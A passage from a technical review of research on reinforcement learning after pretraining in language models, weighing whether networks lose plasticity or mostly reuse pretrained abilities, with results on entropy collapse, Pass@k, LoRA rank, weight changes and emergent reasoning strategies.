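In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to handle customer requests for a shop. On the shop test, the repaired model scored 77.0, against 78.3 for the moderately trained copy and 70.3 for the over-trained one. On a similar airline test, the over-trained copy scored highest of the three. These results are more mixed than Liu and colleagues' claim that the repaired model matched or beat the moderately trained copy on both tests.

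These results don't fit well with the survival argument, that long pretraining leaves a network RL can't rebuild. SFT made the model hard to change, and moving its weights back towards their pretrained values made it easier to change. However, the comparison tables don't include RL run directly on the base model, and averaging the weights may help simply by making the model less confident.

Resetting a language model to its base model is much safer than resetting it to random weights, as is done with game agents, as long as the developer still has a copy of the base model.

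### How RL narrows its own choices

RL can also make a model overconfident on its own. The model samples rewarded answers more often, so it gets more reward for them and tries fewer alternatives. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents this in a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. The agent started at about the same entropy as Liu and colleagues' 2-epoch copy.

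In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) studied what such a model loses. They used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on about 40,000 mathematics problems, and measured the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt (Pass@1) and at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256). In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, Pass@1 rose throughout training, but Pass@256 dropped below the base model's level after about 300 steps and kept falling.

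Pass@1 and Pass@256 can move in opposite directions because a model given many attempts can solve problems it rarely gets right. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256. If RL lowers the rate to 0.1%, Pass@1 on that problem falls by less than one percentage point, but the chance of solving it in 256 attempts falls to 23%.

On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's Pass@1 from 11.6% to 29.4% but lowered its Pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%. Nguyen and colleagues say this narrowing tends to be worse in larger models. The two Qwen sizes fit that pattern on three of the four benchmarks, but on the fourth, the 2024 AIME competition, the larger model's score with many attempts went up.

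They start from the sampling effect, which leaves rare correct answers with few updates. If a problem has two correct answers, the more probable one gets more of the update, so the gap between them widens. Training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others, because they share the same weights. Nguyen and colleagues found that updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to problems outside the batch. PPO's limit on policy change, which GRPO borrows, didn't prevent this, just as it hadn't protected Moalla and colleagues' game agents.

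In one case, RL made models use a pretrained method less. The Qwen models could solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language, and language worked better at first on the training problems. During RL, the models used code less and less, even on the Minerva questions, where code had at first been more accurate.

RL had not built a replacement for the pretrained methods here. It had chosen between them, which is the sort of reuse that the survival argument expects, but one of the methods had nearly disappeared from the model's answers. An auditor could have been right that the surviving method came from pretraining and still been wrong to expect everything the base model did. (The code method may also have survived inside the network, unused. Measurements of the model's answers can't settle that.)

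The narrowing can be avoided. Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most probable answer was wrong, and added a penalty for making the base model's answers less likely. For the 7-billion-weight model on Minerva, these changes together raised Pass@256 to 71.7%, above the base model, and gave a slightly better Pass@1 than GRPO. Both changes work against the loss of rare answers, but the main comparison doesn't separate their effects.

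### Keeping a long run going

Much of the work on long RL runs treats falling entropy as the problem to fix. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a stronger entropy bonus prevented entropy from collapsing and improved test results. Making sampling more random only delays the collapse, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

Shen found that an ordinary entropy bonus adds little for language models because it pulls the model towards giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability, and nearly all of those tokens are useless at any given point. His version counts only the most probable tokens and adjusts the strength of the bonus during training. It beat the ordinary bonus on mathematics tests.

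*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens from attempts that did better than average, and reduces it by changing how much weight those tokens get. It also finds that the diversity of the training data affects entropy.

Sometimes a run stalls for reasons outside the network's weights. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), continuing a run led to a sharp drop in its score on programming problems. In other cases, progress levelled off while the model suddenly moved further from its reference copy, an earlier version that a penalty pulls it towards. The researchers replaced the reference copy with the current model and cleared the optimiser's running averages, without changing the model's weights, and training continued productively. If this was enough to get the model learning again, its weights had not become rigid,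 and the stall came from the penalty or the optimiser's running averages.

A model can also look rigid because it lacks a learning signal. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, trained models on extremely hard mathematics problems. The models made no progress when rewarded only for the final result, but improved when rewarded for partial progress, segment by segment, using one reference solution for each problem. A developer who had tried only the first method might have concluded that the network couldn't learn the task.

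### Low-rank adapters

Developers can also impose rigidity through the way they update a model. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves each pretrained weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

The rank is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*. For a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix *W*, a rank-8 adapter has about 25,000 trainable numbers, 1% as many as *W*. A rank-256 adapter has about 790,000, a third as many.

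Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, trained five models of up to 1.5 billion weights with GRPO, using adapters of rank 8, 64 and 256. Each run took less than 24 hours on one GPU. Low rank kept the models close to their starting point. The entropy of a general-purpose Qwen model changed by 5.5% at rank 8 and by 60% at rank 256.

High rank let the models change more, with mixed results. DeepScaleR, a model that had already received a lot of RL, improved most. Its single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, so earlier RL hadn't used up its ability to learn. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics got worse on the MATH-500 test at rank 256.

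Khan and colleagues call the specialised models rigid, but the mathematics model changed a good deal and got worse, which is closer to fragility. Their benchmark table also looks unreliable, because two of the five models have almost identical scores before and after training on all nine measures, even though RL at the higher ranks had cut their entropy by 60% or more and raised their MATH-500 scores.

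### Measuring later learning directly

Most of these studies infer plasticity from how well the RL goes. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, measured it on a separate task afterwards. He trained pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a small text game in which the model chooses A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward when it chose one particular sequence. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order whatever it chose, a design from experiments on learned helplessness in dogs.

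After 64 updates, both copies in each pair learned a new version of the game. Copies whose rewards had depended on their answers gained 4.0 points more expected reward than their twins, whose rewards had not, and they gained more in all eight pairs. Copies with no reward training learned about as fast as the twins. So a little RL with informative rewards had made the models learn faster, and RL with rewards unrelated to their answers had done little harm.

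Schulz also ruled out practice as the whole explanation. In a second experiment, both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. That copy again learned a new task faster, in all 16 pairs.

The effect was only on learning speed, since both groups in the first experiment reached about the same level after 16 updates. The games are tiny, and Schulz trained only parts of the last four layers. In the first experiment's test, he calculated the expected reward exactly from the model's probabilities, so no copy had to sample the right answer before it could learn from it. That removes one of the two obstacles an overconfident model faces in ordinary RL.

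Sixty-four updates are too few to show much about a run of many thousands. A developer could track plasticity through such a run by testing saved checkpoints, as Zyphra did, on a kind of problem that the run leaves out. Training each checkpoint on that kind of problem once with SFT and once with RL would show whether the network had become harder to change or had only stopped generating other answers.

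## Reasoning reinforcement learning and why it changes little inside the model

Several groups have compared the internals of language models before and after reasoning RL, and most found small differences. A model might change little because it has lost plasticity, or because a small change was enough to earn the reward. Only a loss of plasticity would keep pretrained structure in place when a later task required a larger change, so small differences alone don't show that the structure would survive further RL.

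### How far RL moves a pretrained model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, some with SFT and others with one pass of GRPO, an RL method. They then gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to the original model and to SFT and RL copies that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. For each model, they recorded which paragraphs produced similar internal activity, and they scored how closely these patterns matched between models, with 1 meaning a full match. The RL copies scored 0.94 against the original and the SFT copies 0.56. Because Wikipedia paragraphs have little to do with the new tasks, the score measures how much training disturbed the rest of the model, and it could miss a large change in how the model handles mathematics.

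Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps and saved a copy every 50 steps. They then trained a single sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, on the activity of all the copies, so that each feature meant the same thing in every copy. The largest change in any feature's average activity was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, close to the output. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas.

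The change looks less trivial because the overlap between the active features and the original model's had fallen to 72% by the last copy, and because the autoencoder left about half of the variation in activity unexplained, so it could have missed other changes. But the model hadn't learned much. The reward required the answer to appear in a special wrapper. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17.5% when only wrapped answers counted, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when the researchers ignored the format. RL had mostly taught the model to wrap its answers, which shouldn't require rebuilding the network.

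Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the effect of RL without changing any of the base model's weights. They did this for four base models and their RL-trained versions:

1. They sorted the sentences in the RL-trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each kind, they found a vector that makes the base model produce that sort of step when added to its internal activity.
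3. They let the base model write, with the RL-trained model reading along. Wherever the two would have chosen different next tokens, the RL-trained model's activity determined which vector to add.

The table shows what share of the gap between the base model and the RL-trained model this hybrid closed. GSM8K contains school word problems, and the other two tests contain harder competition problems.

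| Weights | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| 1.5 billion | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| 7 billion | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| 32 billion | 94% | 60% | 49% |

The average is 76%, although the hybrid added a vector at only 5 to 12% of tokens. For four models that were trained to reason by SFT on another model's answers, the average was about 8%. (Venhoff and colleagues give 11%, which fits their table only if the average includes a model that had both SFT and RL.) Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse. So the base models could already carry out many of the steps. The hybrid doesn't show that they could choose when to take them, because the RL-trained model made that choice every time.

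The weights themselves also change in a simple way. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted each weight matrix before RL from the same matrix after RL, in models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Any such difference is a sum of simple patterns, strongest first:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Cai and colleagues kept only the first pattern, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the base model. For a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix, this replaces 2.4 million numbers with about 3,000. The resulting models reached, on average, 99% of the accuracy of the fully trained ones. Cai and colleagues overstate this result by calling it 99% of the gain. If RL raised a model from 60% to 80%, a simplified model at 79.2% would have 99% of the final accuracy but 96% of the gain, and the base model would already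 have 75% of the final accuracy. Still, the same simplification did not give comparable results for SFT, whose total change to the weights was 10 to 100 times larger.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL's changes had full rank, but a full-rank matrix can still have one strong pattern and many faint ones.

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that proposed optimization readiness, fitted a straight line to the path of each weight during training, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The fit, measured by *R*², is 1 for a perfect line, and was typically near 0.8 under RL and 0.4 under SFT. A random walk fitted against time has an average *R*² of about 0.44, so the SFT weights looked no straighter than chance, while the RL weights drifted steadily in one direction.

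### Two explanations

Reasoning RL may change little inside the model because the network is rigid, as the survival argument claims. The rival explanation is that RL reuses what the model can already do. The network could change a lot, but RL learns from the model's own answers, and the easiest way to earn more reward is to produce the good ones more often. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this in a simplified setting. If a model answers a question with correct solution A 30% of the time, correct solution B 10% of the time, and something wrong the other 60%, RL with a right-or-wrong reward moves it towards 75% A and 25% B, keeping the 3-to-1 ratio between them.

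The KL divergence measures how far this is from the starting point. For a new distribution *q* and an old one *p*, it is Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*). Here it is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. In general, this minimum is −ln *P*, where *P* is the starting probability of a correct answer. SFT on examples that always use B would end at a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.3.

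The proof assumes a set of possible models with a convenient shape that neural networks don't have, as the paper acknowledges. It also covers the model's outputs, not its weights. The experiments still support the main idea. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers forgot roughly as little as GRPO, while two methods that used answers from elsewhere forgot much more. In a small image problem, SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's predictions forgot even less than RL. Training toward targets close to what the model already predicted protected old abilities, and SFT can do this too.

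The two explanations differ in what they lead us to expect:

| | Rigidity | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Continued gains | Gains stop even while the model still finds rewarded answers | Gains last as long as the model finds rewarded answers |
| Resets | Partly resetting the weights lets RL achieve more | Resetting the weights mostly destroys useful parts |
| Gradients and movement | Gradients vanish, or stay large without getting the weights anywhere | Weights move a short way in a steady direction |
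| Model size | Small models are the most rigid, since they lose plasticity earliest | Large models need the least change, since they already know more |

### Checking the predictions

The comparison with SFT is already strong evidence against rigidity. Copies of the same 3-billion-weight model reached similar accuracy under SFT and RL, but SFT moved them much further from the original, so the model could still change. Smaller steps alone are unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for the two methods.

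Du and colleagues' 600-step run appeared to level off because its learning rate shrank towards zero. When they restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, the model got 41% of problems right whatever the format, against 30% for the original model, a much larger gain than in the first 600 steps. The formatting changes had come first, with 86% of the total growth in features complete by step 50. Measuring only the early part of the run would therefore have suggested that RL teaches formatting and then stops improving the model.

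The clearest result on resets comes from Liu and colleagues, who moved an over-trained model halfway back to its base weights and found that RL then worked better. Because this used the pretrained weights to remove rigidity caused by SFT, it is little evidence about whether pretraining causes rigidity. A direct test would shrink and perturb a base model's weights, restore its predictions with a little more pretraining, and compare its RL results with those of an untouched copy given the same extra pretraining. If the treated copy learned more from RL, the untouched one must have lost some plasticity.

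Wang and colleagues found that the weights follow nearly straight paths during training, which is evidence of steady movement. If the network were becoming rigid, we'd expect the weights to slow down, as they did in the Atari agent that cycled through five games. Wang and colleagues attribute the straightness to noise in the reward. A correct answer earns credit for every token in it, including the bad ones, so individual updates point in many directions and only the patterns common to many successful answers add up.

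A rough calculation shows why this makes paths both short and straight. If a weight takes steps of size 1 and goes up 53% of the time, then after 1,000 steps its expected drift is 60, with random scatter of about 32, although it has travelled a total distance of 1,000. After 10,000 steps the drift is 600 and the scatter about 100, so the path looks straighter the longer training goes on, even if the network is not rigid.

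Wang and colleagues also prove that the GRPO gradient stays close to one fixed direction, the average gradient of the answers that succeeded at the start. The proof assumes that the network responds to weight changes in nearly the same way throughout training. That assumption is reasonable when the changes are small, so the proof can't explain why they are small.

Reinforcement learning changes little inside the model partly because developers choose small learning rates. Wang and colleagues describe 10⁻⁶ as typical. When they raised the rate to 10⁻⁵, training became less stable and the model's score on the 2024 AIME competition fell by roughly 30%. The weights could move faster, but the model got worse, which looks like the fragility of OLMo-1B rather than rigidity.

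Neither explanation accounts well for the effect of model size. RL raised the MATH-500 score by 9 points at half a billion weights and by 35 points at 32 billion. Small models might have gained less because they were more rigid or just because they were less capable. The reuse explanation predicts that steering should recover more of the gain in larger models. It does on the school problems, but on the harder tests recovery falls from nearly all of the gain at the smallest size to about half at the two largest. Either the large models learned something from RL that was not in the base model, or 5 to 15 vectors were too few to capture what they learned. Venhoff and colleagues restrict their claims about missing mechanisms to the models trained with SFT, but missing mechanisms might also explain the half of RL's gains that steering did not recover in the large models.

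The evidence therefore favours reuse, but it has an important gap at the larger sizes and comes from fairly easy conditions. If a model already solves a problem occasionally, RL has something to strengthen. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a mathematics model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and sampled the original model 64 times on each. The original model solved all 29 at least once.

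### Strategies the starting model almost never produced

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found a case where many more samples didn't help. They gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, logic circuits to simplify in at most 128 tokens. A circuit is a list of gates, and the model rewrites it line by line. Suppose *g*₁ = *B* xor *B* and *g*₂ = *A* xor *g*₁, where "xor" is true when exactly one of its inputs is. Working one gate at a time, the model would write *g*₁ = 0 and then *g*₂ = *A*. It could also go straight from *A* xor (*B* xor *B*) to *A*, which saves a line.

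To limit how much the model could rely on what it had learned about logic in pretraining, the researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens. They used SFT to teach the model what the tokens did and how to remove one gate at a time, but showed it none of the combined steps they later looked for. They then ran GRPO, rewarding only the final answer.

Before RL, the model solved 39 of the 40 test circuits that fit within 128 tokens when simplified one gate at a time. It rarely solved longer circuits, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts at each circuit, it solved 27 of 40 circuits that required it to save one line, 20 that required two, 6 that required three and 4 that required four. Every solution used at least one valid combined step, and an exact check found none that relied on a wrong one.

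The model had also learned more than fixed phrases. Although variable names changed from circuit to circuit, it applied the two kinds of combined step that RL had required in every test circuit where they fitted, 20 for one kind and 22 for the other. A closely related step that RL had never required worked in 7 of 9 circuits, but a different kind of simplification, turning (*X* and *Y*) or *X* into *X*, worked in none of 11.

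### How RL built them

To see how such strategies arise, the researchers built a second setting in which they controlled everything, including pretraining. They trained a transformer from scratch (about 38 million weights, judging by its dimensions) on an invented language of letter strings, with rules for expanding a letter into a string and contracting the string back into the letter. RL then rewarded the model for contracting a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model could solve such problems in 16 attempts.

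The new strategies came late. Contractions that combined several steps became common from about iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps at about 12,500. A method that trained only on the model's successful attempts improved faster than RL at first but then levelled off, largely because it copied mistakes.

GRPO avoids this by comparing attempts at the same problem. If *n* of *G* attempts succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures, GRPO strengthens or weakens that step according to the sign of

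*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*).

Suppose two of four attempts succeed. A valid combined step that appears in both successes and no failures scores 1 − 0 = 1. An invalid shortcut that appears in one success and one failure scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so GRPO neither strengthens nor weakens it. Training on successes alone would strengthen both.

Pretraining still determined what RL could build. When the pretraining data seldom contained several contractions in a row, RL never reliably found the combined steps, and adding more contractions without putting them in sequence didn't help. The model had to see small steps chained together before RL could compress them.

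### What this implies for plasticity

A network that could no longer learn would not have acquired these steps. After full pretraining and SFT, Qwen3-4B still learned a method from feedback that was only "right" or "wrong", and then used it on new circuits. The small model was still finding new methods thousands of iterations into RL. Both results are hard to reconcile with the claim that heavy RL can't add anything.

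The new methods may still be modest. The 128-token limit made the long circuits hard, and the starting model might have solved many of them with more tokens. RL taught it to do known work in fewer lines. The starting model had also been through SFT, and the original Qwen3-4B had very probably been trained on plenty of Boolean algebra. The combined steps could come partly from that training, despite the disguised gates. Abdulsalam and colleagues didn't examine the weights or internal activity, so we don't know whether RL changed the model much internally.

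But the output must have changed a good deal on these circuits. If the starting model solved a circuit in fewer than 1 of 1,024 attempts, the smallest possible KL divergence from its old behaviour on that circuit is about ln 1,024 = 6.9, over seven times the 0.92 in the earlier example. RL's bias toward nearby solutions keeps a model close to its starting point only when a good solution exists nearby.

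This calls for a weaker version of the reuse explanation. RL can assemble new strategies from old parts as well as choose among strategies the model already has. Someone who had catalogued every mechanism of the starting model could have found the parts and still failed to predict the new strategy.

### The missing baseline

The test for ossification compares the pretrained model with a model of the same size that starts from random weights, but RL gives the second model almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a correct answer is 10 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A network choosing tokens uniformly at random would write that answer once in about 10⁴⁷ attempts. In both GRPO and the RL method used in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026), a problem with only wrong attempts produces no update. The pretrained model would therefore win,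 but the result wouldn't measure its plasticity.

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoid part of this problem with their rewrite language, which let them pretrain a small model in several ways and give each version the same RL. But every version had some pretraining, so their experiment shows which kinds of pretraining help, not whether pretraining also harms the model in some way.

Song and colleagues come closer to testing the whole of training. They trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch on 20 billion tokens of text and 510 million tokens of worked solutions to reasoning puzzles. In the usual arrangement, the model trains on the text, then on the solutions, and then with RL on new combinations of the same operations. The alternative mixes the solutions into the last part of pretraining, and then mixes RL answers with solutions and ordinary text. The RL phase lasted 6,000 updates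 in one version and 12,000 in another. For the same total compute, the mixed arrangement reached higher accuracy and solved more problems at least once in 16 attempts. The researchers also report that it made the model a better starting point for learning further tasks.

That result fits the finding that gradual task changes do less harm than abrupt ones. But it could equally come from the continued supply of worked solutions during RL, which would help any network. RL still began after most of the pretraining, so this isn't a from-scratch baseline either.

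A feasible substitute would vary the length of pretraining, as the OLMo-1B experiments did, and give every copy the same RL. Copies with more pretraining would start with higher scores, so the comparison would need to include final scores after a long run as well as gains. Training the copies with SFT on the same task would again separate a sampling problem from a loss of plasticity. If the longest-pretrained copy finished behind the others under both RL and SFT, that would be the closest thing to ossification that RL on a language model could show.

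### What more compute buys

The share of RL's compute that goes into updating the network depends on how much compute it takes to write the attempts. Writing a token takes roughly 2 operations per weight, and training on one takes roughly 6. If the developer trains once on every token the model writes, writing the attempts takes a quarter of the compute. Song and colleagues' method uses only correct attempts for the update. If 10% of attempts are correct and the trainer skips the rest, the model writes 10 tokens for each one used in training. Writing them takes 20 operations per weight and training takes 6, so writing takes 77% of the compute.

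Extra compute can also go into generating more text for each update instead of making more updates. Shenfeld and colleagues generated 64 attempts at each of 8 questions, 512 in total, before training on them once or twice. Doubling the number of attempts or the length of the answers doubles the compute without adding an update.

The number of steps matters because Adam moves a weight by at most about one learning rate per step. A run of 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ can therefore move a weight by at most about 0.01. The limit for Llama 3 405B's pretraining, which took 1.2 million steps at an average of half the peak learning rate, is about 50, or 5,000 times as far. Real weights move much less than either limit because their steps partly cancel out. A developer could therefore spend more compute on RL than on pretraining and still leave nearly every weight close to its pretrained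 value by using small steps and large batches.

Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. Cai and colleagues used the early part of an RL run to predict its final weights, which made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the final performance. Wang and colleagues extrapolated the weights along their straight paths, returning to ordinary RL at intervals to correct errors, and matched standard RL's performance 6.1 times faster. In these runs, most of the compute moved the weights further in a direction that the early steps had already set.

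It's unclear whether that would hold for a run that discovers something late. In the rewrite language, combined steps became common only after about 5,000 iterations, and we don't know whether the weights were still following their original line by then. Extending the line from iteration 4,000 would test this with little compute. If the extrapolated model used combined steps, earlier training was already moving the weights towards them. If it used only single steps, later training had moved the weights in a new direction, and the first few thousand steps of RL would be a poor guide to what a much longer run might build.
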